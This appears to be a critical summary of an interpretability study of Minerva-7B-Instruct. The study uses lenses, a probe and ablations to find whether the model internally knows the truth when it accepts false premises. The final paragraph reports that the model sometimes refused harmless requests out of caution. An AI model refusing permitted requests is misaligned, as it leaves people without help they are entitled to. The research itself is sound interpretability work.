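*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) compares lenses, a probe and ablations on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mostly on Italian and English. The prompts presented falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways. Minerva accepted the falsehood for 18 of the facts when a question presupposed it, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" It made between one and four errors when the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth.

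Over all 125 prompts there were 29 errors. For each, the researchers checked whether the right name, such as "Paris", was among a lens's top ten tokens in layers 19 to 29. They also trained a linear probe to tell false premises from true ones. In the 25 cases where the Jacobian lens showed the right name, they then ablated a direction in the same layers and generated the answer again. For the lenses, this was the direction of the false name, and for the probe it was the probe's own direction:

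| Technique | Truth detected, of 29 errors | Right name restored, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 25 | 13 |
| Logit lens | 21 | 12 |
| Linear probe | 14 | 0 |

The last column comes from an automatic check for the right name. Human annotators accepted 11 of the Jacobian lens's 13 corrections as real and judged that the ablation had made three other answers worse. Ablating a random direction corrected no answers. The Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens for reading, but the difference could be due to chance, and the two were equally useful for intervening.

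Davide and Collovà conclude that the probe's direction can be decoded but doesn't control the answer. Their test can't establish this. The probe detects that a premise is false, and erasing that information would make the model less likely to correct it. The test should therefore produce zero corrections even if the model uses the direction. Pushing the activations towards "false premise" would have been a better test.

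The lens result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a prompt that mentions France may make "Paris" readable by association, and the researchers report no false-positive rate for either lens. When they removed the right name's direction from answers that had been correct, the name disappeared in 99 of 116 cases, but the sentence around it often stayed intact. The ablation may therefore work mainly by preventing the model from writing a particular word. If it removes "London", the model would then write another name instead, which need not come from the "Paris" that the lens had read.

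A second experiment has no causal test. Davide and Collovà wrote 124 pairs of prompts, each with a risky request and a similar harmless one. In 79 pairs, Minerva either complied with both requests or refused both out of caution. Using the Jacobian lens to compare compliance words with refusal words, they found that the model leaned more towards refusal on the risky prompt in 10 of the 12 categories. After correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant only for sycophancy and confidentiality. They plan to ablate the compliance and refusal directions to test whether this difference affects what the model does.
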